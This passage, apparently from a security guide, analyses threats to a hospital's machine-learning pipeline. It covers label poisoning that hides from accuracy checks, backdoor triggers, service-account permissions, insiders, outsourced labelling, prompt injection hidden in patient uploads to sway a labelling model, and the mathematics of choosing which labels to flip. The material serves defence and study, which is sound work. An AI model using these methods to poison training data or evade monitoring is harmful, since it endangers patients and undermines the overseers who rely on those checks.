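When both sets of labels are false, the poisoned model scores higher than the sound one did, because it matches the attacker's labels perfectly. Separate accuracy figures for tumours and healthy scans would not reveal the problem either, since the small tumours are now labelled healthy. The number of scans labelled "tumour" would fall by 60, but staff would notice only if they had an earlier count they could trust.

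The two alarms in the table are also hard to tell apart, because the figures, 90.2% and 89.6%, do not show whether the labels or the model are at fault. A false alarm wastes staff time, and if staff respond by retraining, it may also help an attacker who has already altered the training labels. Poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it, so the attacker could use a false alarm to bring the next training run forward.

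Experiments on poisoning often assume that no one has tampered with the test labels. For example, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses clean test data to measure the effect of flipped training labels. A hospital that gets all its labels from one source cannot be sure that its test data is clean.

Even with honest labels, an attack may not show up in overall accuracy. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training data, describes two cases in which a poisoned model looks normal. In one, the attacker wants the model to misclassify a single chosen input, which hardly changes overall accuracy. In the other, the attacker plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which clean test data lacks.

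An attack on a rare class can escape notice for a similar reason. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a model to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 street recordings, after changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car". The model mistook 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars, yet its overall accuracy remained at 87.6%. Trucks made up less than 3% of the recordings, so missing them all would lower accuracy by less than three percentage points. The same limit applies to any rare class, as long as the attack does not worsen performance on the others. The experiment was small, with one compact model and three training runs for each setting. The training set contained only about 182 trucks, so the 48 changes affected roughly a quarter of them.

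Likewise, if only 10 of the hospital's 1,000 validation scans showed a small tumour, a model that missed all 10 would lose at most one percentage point of accuracy, too little to trigger an alarm. Measuring accuracy for each type of tumour would reveal the problem, but only if the validation labels were correct.

Independent labels can come from back testing, ENISA's term for comparing a model's predictions with what later turned out to be true. A hospital could compare predictions with biopsy results, provided the results reached the monitoring program without passing through data engineering. An intruder with access only to data engineering could then no longer hide the damage, but an intruder in the central healthcare system still might if the biopsy results came from there.

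Denial of service also deserves more attention on this flow than Jaal gives it. Jaal calls it irrelevant unless it leads to tampering or disclosure, because the flow is not in regular use, but also warns that denial of service against the monitoring process could keep a faulty model in use for longer. Blocking the validation data would have the same effect, since the monitoring program would have nothing to compare the predictions with. The pipeline should therefore raise an alarm whenever a check fails to run.

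An analyst who relies on standard lists of attacks could overlook this flow. NIST names six capabilities that an attacker might have, including control of training data, the model and testing data. NIST uses "control of testing data" to mean altering the inputs to a deployed model. None of the six covers control of the labels used to evaluate that model.

### Whether the three trusted flows deserve trust

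Jaal and Bahsi rely on unspecified organisational procedures to protect the trained model when it is sent for tuning, but they take theft and replacement seriously one step later, when the tuned model is sent to the registry. A model stolen before tuning may be slightly less accurate but is still valuable. If an attacker replaces the model before tuning, the hospital's staff might tune and release the attacker's version.

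ENISA provides some support for treating tuning and training as one zone. It separates them to show how their functions differ, but says that in most systems both are probably part of the training process. If one program does both, the model never leaves it, so there is no transfer to protect. But when separate teams do them on separate machines, the model has to be moved, and the hospital needs evidence that its procedures work.

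A written policy would be weak evidence. A list of every account that can change the model while it waits between the teams, taken from the server's permissions, would be better. The training program could also compute a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the tuning program could reject a model whose hash does not match. The hospital would need to store the hash where an intruder who can change the model file cannot change the hash. Staff could then test the check by substituting a harmless model and seeing whether the tuning program rejects it.

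A hospital with all this evidence would have good reason to trust the flow as far as outsiders are concerned. But it would also be checking the model on arrival, as it would for an untrusted flow, so it might as well draw the boundary, which only adds one more flow to analyse.

These checks do not stop a dishonest member of the training team, because a model sabotaged during training would still have a valid hash. Rogelberg (2024) reported that ByteDance had dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. According to Insurance Journal (2024), which relied on a Chinese report of an internal memo, the company alleged that the intern had manipulated code and made unauthorised changes to the team's own training tasks. ByteDance said that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected, and that rumours about the scale of the damage were seriously exaggerated. If the allegations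 are true, the sabotage took place entirely within a zone that the hospital diagram would mark as trusted.

The hospital diagram also seems to lack a flow into tuning. ENISA says that tuning uses a validation set separate from the training and test sets, but in the diagram the tuning process receives only the trained model, so it is unclear how it gets the labelled examples it needs to compare settings. They stay inside the trusted zone if the training team passes them on, but if the tuning team fetches them from data engineering, they cross a boundary and the diagram should show another untrusted flow. Someone who altered these labels could make the tuning team choose worse settings without changing the training data.

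The two maintenance flows also require trust that the registry and the monitoring process will keep data confidential. Jaal lists disclosure as a threat to performance validation data because the data may come from real patients. The monitoring program then sends the same patients' data, without the labels, to the registry as maintenance queries. A hospital that encrypts the validation data in transit should also encrypt the queries, particularly if the two programs run on different machines.

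### Eighteen threats and four reviewers

Jaal and Bahsi count 18 threats to the machine learning part of the system: 10 to flows, three to the model registry and five to processes. They class eight as adversarial and 10 as conventional. The full list, in the thesis, contains 11 distinct threats, some of which apply to more than one kind of element.

| Threat | Type | Flows | Registry | Processes |
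|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adversarial | Handover | | Data engineering |
| Evasion | Adversarial | Query | | |
| Model extraction | Adversarial | Prediction | | |
| Membership inference | Adversarial | Prediction | | |
| Data reconstruction | Adversarial | Prediction | | |
| Model reprogramming (altering a model so that it gives wrong or biased results) | Adversarial | | × | Training, tuning |
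| Loss of data confidentiality | Conventional | Raw data, handover, performance validation data | | Data engineering, monitoring, central healthcare system |
| Untrustworthy data | Conventional | Raw data | | Central healthcare system |
| Model replacement | Conventional | Model deployment | × | |
| Model theft | Conventional | Model deployment | × | Training, tuning |
| Denial of service | Conventional | Query | | |

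The total of 18 threats depends on the counting method. For instance, loss of confidentiality on three flows counts as one threat. Counting each affected element separately would give 24. The total is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the system is or how it compares with another.

The list also leaves out three threats that Jaal describes in the text of the thesis: tampering with predictions, eavesdropping on queries and altering the performance validation data. A hospital should therefore work from the full analysis of each flow rather than use the list as a checklist.

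Four experts reviewed the diagram and the threats in a 27-question survey. They came from the authors' professional networks and averaged more than five years' experience in cybersecurity, machine learning or both. All four found the diagram generally sensible and agreed that each of the 11 threats was relevant. Three suggested starting performance monitoring earlier, during tuning, so that engineers could adjust the model before releasing it.

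The experts approved a broader claim about data poisoning than the one Jaal published. The questionnaire described it as a threat to the handover, data engineering, performance validation data and the monitoring process. The final list names only the handover and data engineering, and Jaal does not explain the change. The broader version was better, because false validation labels can easily hide a poisoned model.

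The experts also named threats they thought were missing. One wanted more on privilege escalation, human error, rogue employees and physical attacks, another raised insider threats, and a third mentioned backdoors. In the thesis, Jaal replied that these threats exist but are not specific to machine learning, so they do not belong on the list. The later paper repeats this reply but concedes that privilege escalation and insiders could be reconsidered, and that backdoors can target parts of model development.

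The reply is unconvincing because 10 of the 18 listed threats are conventional by the paper's own classification. If the list includes stealing a model file, it should also include an employee misusing permission to change one. ENISA counts malicious insiders who steal or sabotage datasets among potential attackers of AI systems.

The disagreement over backdoors may be partly about what the word means. In computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and Jaal uses the term in this sense when explaining how an attacker might reach the data engineering process. In machine learning, it usually means a hidden behaviour in the model. NIST classes planting such behaviour through training data as a type of poisoning, and Jaal mentions it as one possible result of tampering with the handover. The reply is reasonable if "backdoor" means a hidden way into a system, but wrong if it means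 a hidden behaviour in the model.

The review cannot show how complete the list is. Most of the questions about threats concerned whether a given threat was relevant, which is easy to agree with, and only one was directly about what was missing. Jaal nevertheless concludes from the answers that the thesis has identified all the relevant threats specific to machine learning. The paper is more careful in acknowledging that there is no ground truth, meaning no established list of the real threats to compare the results with. Without one, nobody can calculate what share of the threats the analysis found.

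Jaal and Bahsi also do not rank the threats or propose countermeasures. One of the experts asked them to estimate each threat's impact, but they left this to future work. The thesis includes some comments on severity, for example on how little a delay to the training data matters. A hospital could start its own ranking from these comments, but it would have to estimate how likely each attack is and how many patients it could harm.

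## Where boundaries between teams are not enough

A boundary drawn between two hospital teams on a diagram keeps an intruder out only if the teams have separate accounts and permissions. An organisation chart is a poor guide to this, because teams with different managers often share a login system, storage and automation. An analyst therefore needs to compare the diagram with the permissions that the machines enforce.

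### Two teams and one service account

Suppose a data engineering team keeps labelled scans in a label store, and a modelling team trains models and submits them for release. The diagram shows two boundaries between the label store and the model registry. Each night, a scheduling program imports new labels, starts a training run and publishes the model if it passes a test. The scheduler uses a service account, an account for a program instead of a person. To keep the set-up simple, an engineer gave this account permission to write everywhere.

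| Account | Label store | Training server | Model registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling tool | Write | None | None |
| Data engineers | Write | None | None |
| Modelling team | Read | Write | Read |
| Scheduler's service account | Write | Write | Write |

The first three rows match the diagram, but the fourth makes both boundaries ineffective. An intruder with the scheduler's key can change the training labels, change the validation labels to match, or replace the finished model. Authentication and authorisation would both succeed, because the account is genuine and has permission. If the same account signs the files, the signatures will be valid too.

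The table covers only direct access. To find indirect access, the analyst takes one credential, lists everything it can read or change, looks for other credentials stored in those places, and repeats these steps for each credential found until no new ones turn up. For example, a modelling engineer may have saved the scheduler's key in a notebook on the training server. An intruder who steals that engineer's password can find the key and then write to all three systems, even though the table gives the modelling team only read access to two of them.

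Three questions help to expose such problems:

- **Who can write to each store, directly or through a program?** Anyone who can edit the scheduler's code can make it write with the scheduler's permissions. Administrators who can grant themselves access also belong on the list.
- **Who can approve a change?** Approval adds little if the person who made the change can also give it. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide to AI security from a non-profit organisation, recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying the material that shapes an AI agent's behaviour. The same separation makes sense for labels.
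- **Which credentials do both sides use, and where are the copies?** Copies may sit in notebooks, configuration files and backups.

The answers should come from the permission settings, since staff may not remember what they granted years ago. The hospital can then test those answers by creating a dummy label and a dummy model, and trying to change each from every account that should lack permission. Each attempt should fail and leave an entry in the log.

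In this example, the remedy is to split the service account into three: one account writes labels, another reads labels and writes candidate models, and a third publishes approved models. But if the scheduler holds all three keys in one file, an intruder who gets into the scheduler can still use all three accounts. The publishing key should therefore be kept on another machine, with a program that publishes a model only after someone has approved it.

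A recent attack on LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use, began with a leaked key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), an account from the company behind LiteLLM, traces a compromised release in October 2026 to a master key that the company had accidentally published in a public code repository in May. The company noticed the mistake at the time and removed the file but did not revoke the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The attacker used the key to enter an internal tool and took a token that controlled all of the project's code repositories. The malicious release, which collected credentials from users' machines, stayed on the main index of Python packages for about two hours. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000.

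Malicious LiteLLM releases earlier in the year may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. A training server that installed such a release could expose every key stored on it, so storing fewer keys there would limit the damage.

### Shared machine learning platforms

Many organisations run the whole pipeline on one commercial platform, where staff can prepare data, train models and release them. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson, describes how IBM X-Force attacked such platforms using only valid credentials. Intruders commonly find credentials in shared folders, on internal websites or on staff computers, or trick employees into giving them away. Hawkins and Thompson add that few public rules exist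 for detecting misuse of these platforms.

Hawkins's follow-up, *Becoming the trainer*, examines the systems around model training: notebooks, rented computers, storage for model files, and registries. These systems often hold credentials for one another. A notebook may contain the password for a registry, and a training machine may hold keys to the organisation's main data store. Hawkins's team has carried out the attacks in security tests for IBM's clients, so they work in real organisations. The tests cannot show how common the weaknesses are, because clients who pay for such tests are not a random sample.

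One of these attacks replaced a model using an account with read-only access to the machine learning platform. It worked because the account could also write to the storage where the platform kept its model files. A hospital that checked only the registry's permissions would miss this route. Labels can have the same weakness if the labelling tool strictly limits who can edit what, but its database accepts changes from anyone with the password.

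An analyst diagramming a pipeline on a shared platform should therefore include the storage underneath the label store and the registry. The diagram should also show the service that manages logins and permissions as a process with a flow to every stage. If one ordinary login can change all three stages, they belong in a single zone, even if the platform presents them as separate workspaces. To create boundaries between them, the hospital needs to give each stage its own accounts and storage permissions. Hawkins also recommends using separate administrative accounts for training systems and keeping readable passwords out of notebooks.

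### Insiders

Some attackers already have permission to change the data. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) lists compromised annotators among the insiders who can corrupt training data as it is created. A doctor who deliberately labels a tumour as healthy uses a genuine account for its intended purpose, so no check of identity or permission at the handover will reveal the false label. The same is true if a thief uses an honest doctor's password.

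The hospital can still limit how many labels each person controls. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), advises organisations to vet labellers according to the harm that false labels could cause. Where vetting is not feasible, it suggests dividing the dataset so that no labeller can access a large portion of it.

Any limit on the share of data one person labels should apply to each type of case as well as to the whole dataset. If 20 doctors share 10,000 scans equally, each labels 500, or 5%. But suppose the scans include 200 of a rare tumour and the hospital sends all of them to its one specialist. That doctor still labels 5% of the dataset but controls the labels for every example of the rare tumour. Assigning some of those scans to other qualified doctors would reduce the risk, though a small hospital may not have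 any.

Limits on labellers don't stop data engineers and administrators from changing labels after the doctors have entered them. The hospital needs a second person to approve bulk changes by these staff, and a log that they cannot edit. Staff on the modelling team pose a similar risk, as in the sabotage that ByteDance alleged against an intern. A boundary between teams still helps, because it can stop a dishonest member of one team from altering another team's work.

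### Zero trust and where to stop

Zero trust is a security approach that grants no trust based on location. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST guide, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) advise organisations to assume that an attacker is already on their network. They argue that defences around the edge of the network are insufficient because an attacker who gets past them can move around freely. Under zero trust, every access request needs authentication and authorisation, even if it comes from a machine in the same building, and permission to use one resource does not automatically extend to another.

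This conflicts with Jaal and Bahsi's rule that flows inside a boundary need no analysis. Adding more boundaries does not resolve the conflict. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a hospital system based on a language model into eight zones, yet still treats flows within each zone as "assumed secure due to mutual trust". Smaller zones contain fewer unexamined flows, but an intruder inside a zone still benefits from that assumption.

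The usual reply is that an analyst must trust some part of the system. For example, a program that checks a model's hash depends on the operating system, which depends on its administrators. An analyst who trusted none of them would never finish.

Rose and colleagues accept much of this. They call the area beyond the last check an "implicit trust zone" and compare it to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed through security and can move freely. They want this zone to be as small as possible, but acknowledge that uncertainty cannot be eliminated. They describe their principles as an ideal and expect most organisations to combine zero trust with defences around the edge.

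Analysts therefore have to decide how small to make the trusted zones. Jaal and Bahsi's machine learning diagram has only three trusted flows. Three STRIDE threats apply to each flow, so analysing all three flows would add just nine questions, and there is little reason to leave them out. A hospital with hundreds of internal flows would have to be more selective.

Reviewers can reasonably stop tracing assumptions when they reach one that someone is responsible for and that evidence could disprove. An example is "Only the modelling team can log in to the training server", because the login records would show any exception. "Organisational procedures protect the model" is too vague, because it doesn't specify a procedure that anyone could check.

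### OWASP's five areas

OWASP recommends keeping sensitive development data in separate areas, each open only to people who need to work with that data directly. Its five examples only partly match the hospital's three zones.

| OWASP's area | What it is for | Closest part of the hospital diagram |
|---|---|---|
| External | Training data from outside the organisation | None |
| Application development | Engineers who may need to see training data but not change it | None |
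| Data engineering | Collecting and processing data | Data engineering zone |
| Training | Training models on the processed data | Model development zone |
| Operational | Training data collected while the system is in use | Central healthcare system, which lies outside the three zones |

OWASP's operational area, in the last row, holds data that the system collects in use, such as new patient records. The hospital diagram also has a zone for operation, but that zone contains the model registry and performance monitoring, and sends nothing back for training.

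The hospital diagram leaves out the people in the application development area, the programmers who build the doctors' software. They may want real scans to test it with, but they need only read access for that. Teams building ordinary software can usually test with invented data and keep sensitive records in the live system. OWASP points out that machine learning brings real data into development, because training needs it. A hospital that gives programmers the freedom they have on other projects may therefore let them change its labels.

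OWASP's reason for separating training is that if the training area has its own security, the team there can test incoming data for poisoning that happened at a supplier or during preparation. The tests would be much less useful if an intruder in data engineering could switch them off. Protecting these tests is a stronger reason for a boundary at the handover than the fact that two teams are involved.

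OWASP notes that an AI supply chain may include the organisation itself, because data and models can come from different departments. A radiology department that provides labels is therefore a supplier. The modelling team should ask it the same questions they would ask a labelling company, including who added the labels, who could change them afterwards and how the department would report a security incident. Departments in the same hospital may not be able to sign a contract with each other, but the modelling team can refuse data if the department hasn't answered these questions.

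### Bought models and cloud services

Jaal and Bahsi assume that the hospital runs the whole pipeline. The following table shows how to redraw the diagram for six arrangements in which someone else runs part or all of it, or the labels come from a different source.

| Arrangement | Elements to add | Untrusted flows to add |
|---|---|---|
| Bought model | Vendor | Model and updates from the vendor |
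| Cloud service | Provider and its administrators | Queries to the provider and predictions back, or the labelled data if training happens there |
| Outsourced labelling | Labelling company, labellers and labelling tool | Scans sent out and labels sent back |
| Labels written by a model | Labelling model and a store for its instructions | Records sent to the labelling model and labels sent back |
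| Human preference data | Evaluators, reward model and a store for their rankings | Answers sent to evaluators and rankings sent back |
| Retraining on live data | Store for predictions, user feedback and later diagnoses | Data from daily use sent to data engineering |

When a hospital buys a finished model, the vendor holds the training labels, and the handover no longer appears in the hospital's diagram. The hospital still needs its own labelled scans to test the model, which makes this performance validation data more important. NCSC warns that the risk of contamination rises when the maker does not disclose how it created the model. If the hospital adapts the model using its own scans, the diagram should show the vendor's model file entering at training or tuning, because the adapted model can inherit weaknesses from the original.

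A model file can also contain harmful code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites the 2024 discovery of about 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that could run malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A hospital should therefore open a new model on an isolated machine first. Updates need their own arrow on the diagram because they can change a model after the hospital has tested it, and Batzolis and colleagues point out that they often install automatically without review.

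If the hospital queries a model on a provider's servers, the model registry moves outside the hospital. The maintenance query and maintenance prediction, which Jaal and Bahsi treat as trusted, then cross a boundary. The provider may also change the model without notice, so the hospital needs to keep testing the version its doctors use.

If the hospital instead trains its own model on rented servers, the provider's administrators may be able to reach all three zones. According to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*, attackers stole internal credentials from Fireworks AI, a company that helps developers use open AI models, and used them to enter Uber's account. State notices list at least 7,870 affected people. A customer's strong passwords offer little protection against this kind of attack. These attackers took personal data, but an intruder with write access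 to a hospital's account could also change its labels.

### Outsourced labelling

A hospital that hires a labelling company sends out scans and receives labels. In between, the scans may pass through a labelling tool run by another firm and appear on the home computers of people the hospital doesn't know. The diagram needs a boundary at each of these points, although the hospital can enforce only the one around its own systems. For the others, it relies on contracts and on checking the returned labels.

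Companies that supply training data have had security breaches. In *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (July 2026), Dina reported that the data supplier Mercor had lost its business with Meta because of a breach some months earlier. An intruder may have altered labels, so until the supplier can rule that out, a customer should hold back any labels it received while the intruder had access.

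Attackers can also target the labelling tool. Batzolis and colleagues treat labelling as a separate stage partly for this reason, and list three threats to it: malicious content injected into the platform, manipulated labels, and exposure of data to annotators. The NCSC also advises buyers of labelling software to consider the security of its supply chain.

Someone with access to the labelling tool's settings may be able to change labels without editing them directly. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the final labels depend on the list of permitted labels, the choice of annotators and the policy for settling disagreements. Suppose two doctors label each of 1,000 scans and disagree on 40. If the policy is to record "tumour" when either doctor sees one, all 40 get that label. An intruder who changes the policy to require both doctors to see one would switch all 40 to "no tumour" without altering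 either doctor's answers. The settings therefore belong on the diagram as a data store, with their own list of people who may change them.

### Labels from models and from human preferences

A hospital could also use a language model to read radiologists' reports and label the scans, but doing so removes the protection that comes from dividing the work among many people. Someone who changes the model's instructions controls all the new labels, compared with 5% for a dishonest doctor in the earlier example. Comparing the labels with those from a second, independent model would help, provided the same person cannot change both models.

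An attacker could also use the reports for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a language model will read. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* includes this among the attacks on healthcare systems that use language models. If the hospital lets patients upload documents, one of them could contain hidden instructions for the labelling model to assign a particular label. The hospital would therefore have to treat the raw data as untrusted before labelling as well as before training.

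Batzolis and colleagues give further reasons for treating model-generated data as a separate stage. Models trained repeatedly on other models' output can deteriorate, a problem known as model collapse, and existing biases can grow. Such data may also pass on hidden traits of the model that generated it.

Developers of language models also use people's preferences as labels. They show evaluators two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these preferences to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. There may be no correct answer to check a preference against, so it is harder for an auditor to show that a preference was dishonest than to show that a scan contains a tumour.

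Batzolis and colleagues separate this step from training on example answers because different people supply the data. Curators handle the example answers, evaluators provide the rankings, and other staff train the reward model. The reward model needs its own place on the diagram because someone who tampers with it can distort the language model's training without changing any rankings.

Data sent to evaluators needs protection as well. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts could include sensitive personal information. A hospital that wants people to rate its chatbot's answers should remove patients' details first, or use only evaluators who are allowed to see them.

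### Predictions that return as labels

When a hospital retrains its model on recent patients, the pipeline becomes a loop. A doctor sees the model's prediction on a screen and writes a diagnosis, which a program later turns into a label. Part of the training data is therefore created in the live system, and OWASP points out that it needs the same protection there as the rest. An attacker may not have to break into anything to poison such data. In OWASP's example, fake customers of a shop post positive reviews that teach the system to recommend a product.

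In a hospital, an attack on the model can also corrupt the labels. Suppose the model misses a share m of small tumours, and doctors accept a share a of those misses without an independent test. If tests always find the tumour in the remaining cases, the share of small tumours recorded as "no tumour" is m × a.

| | Small tumours | Missed by the model | Accepted by doctors (a = 80%) | False labels |
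|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 100 | 10 | 8 | 8% |
| Model after an attack | 100 | 50 | 40 | 40% |

The attacker in the second row has never had access to the label store. Restoring the original model stops the false predictions but leaves 40 false labels in the records, where the next training run could use them.

The diagram may already have an arrow for this flow, because diagnoses reach data engineering as raw data. The analyst needs to mark that some of them began as the model's predictions. The hospital can help by recording whether each diagnosis is based on a biopsy, a doctor's independent reading or the model's prediction, and by keeping the last group out of the training labels.

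However, biopsies alone will not correct the model's misses. Doctors usually order a biopsy when they suspect a tumour, so a patient whose tumour the model missed is less likely to get a biopsy. The hospital should therefore pick a random sample of the scans that the model called healthy, and ask doctors who have not seen the predictions to read those scans again.

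## How altered labels change a trained model

A false label affects a model through the training objective, whether an attacker or a tired doctor wrote it. Training compares each of the model's answers with a label. If a scan with a tumour is labelled "no tumour", the correct answer counts as an error, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer less likely.

### How one label moves the parameters

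The effect is easy to calculate for logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability p that a scan shows a tumour. Let y be 1 for the label "tumour" and 0 for "no tumour". At each training step, a scan with features x moves the parameters in proportion to

(y − p) · x

Suppose the model gives a tumour scan a probability of 0.9. With the correct label, the factor (the label minus the predicted probability) is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which moves the model slightly in the right direction. With the false label, it is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, which moves the model nine times as far in the opposite direction. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the same rule for any number of classes.

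A smaller example shows the effect on patients more clearly. A blood test gives readings of 1, 2 and 3 for three healthy patients, and 7, 8 and 9 for three patients with a disease. A simple classifier averages each group, getting 2 and 8, and sets its cut-off halfway between, at 5. It classifies any reading above 5 as diseased.

Now an attacker relabels the 7 as healthy. The healthy average rises to (1 + 2 + 3 + 7) / 4 = 3.25, the diseased average rises to (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, and the cut-off moves to 5.875. The original classifier would have called a new patient with a reading of 5.5 diseased. The retrained classifier calls that patient healthy, even though the attacker changed neither the patient's record nor the classifier's code.

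The altered classifier still classifies a reading of 7 as diseased, because 7 is above 5.875. It is too simple to reproduce the false label, but the change harms borderline patients, because readings between 5 and 5.875 are now classified as healthy. A more flexible model can also reproduce the false label. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example. With the original labels, it also switches from healthy to diseased at 5, but after the change it classifies every reading up to 7.5 as healthy.

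Deep neural networks are highly flexible. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes research in which they fitted their training data perfectly even when the labels were completely random, though they then failed on new data. A low error on the training set therefore doesn't show that the labels are correct.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker who can change only a few labels has to predict what training will do with them. Researchers write this as two nested problems. The inner one is ordinary training, which the hospital carries out on whatever labels it receives:

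θ̂(ỹ) = the θ that minimises (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), ỹᵢ)

The outer problem belongs to the attacker:

choose ỹ to maximise G(θ̂(ỹ)), where ỹᵢ differs from yᵢ for at most k examples

As before, f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's answer for example i, and L measures how far that answer is from the label. The other symbols are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the blood test example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of training examples | 6 |
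| xᵢ | Example i | One reading |
| yᵢ | Its original label | "Diseased" for the 7 |
| ỹᵢ | Its label after the attack | "Healthy" for the 7 |
| ỹ | All n labels after the attack | One changed, five unchanged |
| k | The most labels the attacker can change | 1 |
| θ | The model's parameters | The two averages |
| θ̂(ỹ) | The parameters that training produces from the altered labels | 3.25 and 8.5 |
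| G | The attacker's measure of success | The height of the cut-off |

The averages fit this scheme because a group's average is the number with the smallest total squared distance from its members.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) defines a label-flipping attack in the same way, with r in place of k. The attacker changes at most r of the n labels and leaves the examples unchanged, and the victim then trains on the altered dataset.

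In game theory, a Stackelberg game is one in which one side moves first and the other responds. Here the poisoner moves first and the hospital responds by training a model. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) reverses this order to train a model that withstands attacks. The model moves first, and a simulated attacker responds by flipping the labels that most influence the model.

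With six readings and k = 1, an attacker can try every flip. With 1,000 scans and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten labels to flip, and testing each set would mean training a model, so attackers need shortcuts. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026), which studies models of linked data such as networks of people, splits the task into choosing which examples to relabel and choosing which false label to give each one. If there are only two classes, each example has only one possible false label.

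### Why chosen flips do more harm than random ones

The six readings also show why the choice of labels matters.

| Relabelled readings | Healthy average | Diseased average | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 7 as healthy | 3.25 | 8.5 | 5.875 |
| 8 as healthy | 3.5 | 8 | 5.75 |
| 9 as healthy | 3.75 | 7.5 | 5.625 |
| 3 as diseased | 1.5 | 6.75 | 4.125 |
| 7 as healthy and 3 as diseased | 3.33 | 6.67 | 5 |
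| 7 and 8 as healthy | 4.2 | 9 | 6.6 |

Random flips tend to cancel out. Relabelling both the 7 and the 3 leaves the cut-off at 5, whereas relabelling two diseased readings can raise it to 6.6. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, the two averages move closer together, but the cut-off stays at 5 on average.

A less obvious labelling error can do more harm than an obvious one. Labelling a reading of 9 "healthy" contradicts the original classifier more sharply than doing the same to a 7, but it moves the cut-off less because taking the 9 out of the diseased group lowers that group's average. Bal and colleagues argue something similar about support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on a subset of the training examples called support vectors. Flipping the labels of influential support vectors does more harm than flipping those of the examples farthest from the boundary,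 which an attacker who simply maximised the model's error would choose. Those distant flips are easy to spot, and these classifiers tolerate them fairly well.

In logistic regression, flipping an example's label adds or subtracts exactly its feature vector x from its gradient, whatever probability p the model predicts. An attacker therefore gains most from examples whose features point in the direction they want the parameters to move. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi use this in an attack that, in each round of training, scores every label the attacker can change by how far flipping it would turn the next step from the direction it would otherwise take, then flips the highest-scoring labels. They prove that this is the best choice for a single round of logistic regression when the system averages all participants' contributions, though it may not be the best over a whole training run.

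In experiments on images of handwritten digits and small photographs, label flips chosen by a simulated attacker generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips. But the simulated attacker could read the model's parameters and choose new flips in every round, while someone who alters a hospital's monthly handover gets one attempt and may never see the model.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also separate two limits: the share of the data the attacker can reach, and the share of those labels the attacker may change. An attacker who reaches 50% of the data and changes a tenth of those labels alters 5% of all labels, as does one who reaches 5% of the data and changes every label. They found that, for the same total number of changed labels, wider reach often did more damage because it gives the attacker more labels to choose from. An intruder at the handover could therefore do more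 harm than a dishonest doctor who changes the same number of labels, since the doctor can choose only from the scans assigned to them.

Honest labelling mistakes can also follow a pattern. Doctors are more likely to miss a faint tumour than an obvious one, so their errors may cluster on borderline scans and be mostly missed tumours. Such errors shift the model's decision boundary much as an attacker's would.

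### What the attacker needs to know

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about them, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Label flipping can be a black-box attack, but according to NIST, the attacker may then have to falsify a large share of the labels to make the whole model unusable.

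Gray-box attackers commonly train a substitute model, work out which changes harm it most, and make the same changes to the real training data. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, cite research in which poison designed for a substitute also worked on the real target. To train the substitute, the attacker needs data similar to the victim's. An eavesdropper on the handover has the victim's own data, so keeping labelled data confidential also helps to protect its integrity.

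### What the attacker wants

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy groups attacks on predictive models by three goals: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Poisoning mainly serves the first two. Each type of poisoning has a different G in the two-level problem.

| NIST's term | What G measures | Hospital example | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Errors on all patients | The model misreads scans of every kind | Falls noticeably |
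| Targeted poisoning | Errors on chosen patients or a chosen group | The model misses one patient's tumour, or all small tumours | Small if the cases are rare |
| Backdoor poisoning | How often a trigger produces the attacker's chosen answer | The model calls any scan with a white square in one corner healthy | Little or none |

NIST and STRIDE use "availability" differently. In STRIDE, an intruder who changes labels in transit commits tampering, which violates the integrity of the data. If the resulting model is so inaccurate that doctors stop using it, NIST classes the attack as an availability breakdown, even though every server is running normally. An analyst who combines the two schemes should say whether a term refers to the data or to the model. Cinà and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by calling this type of attack "indiscriminate".

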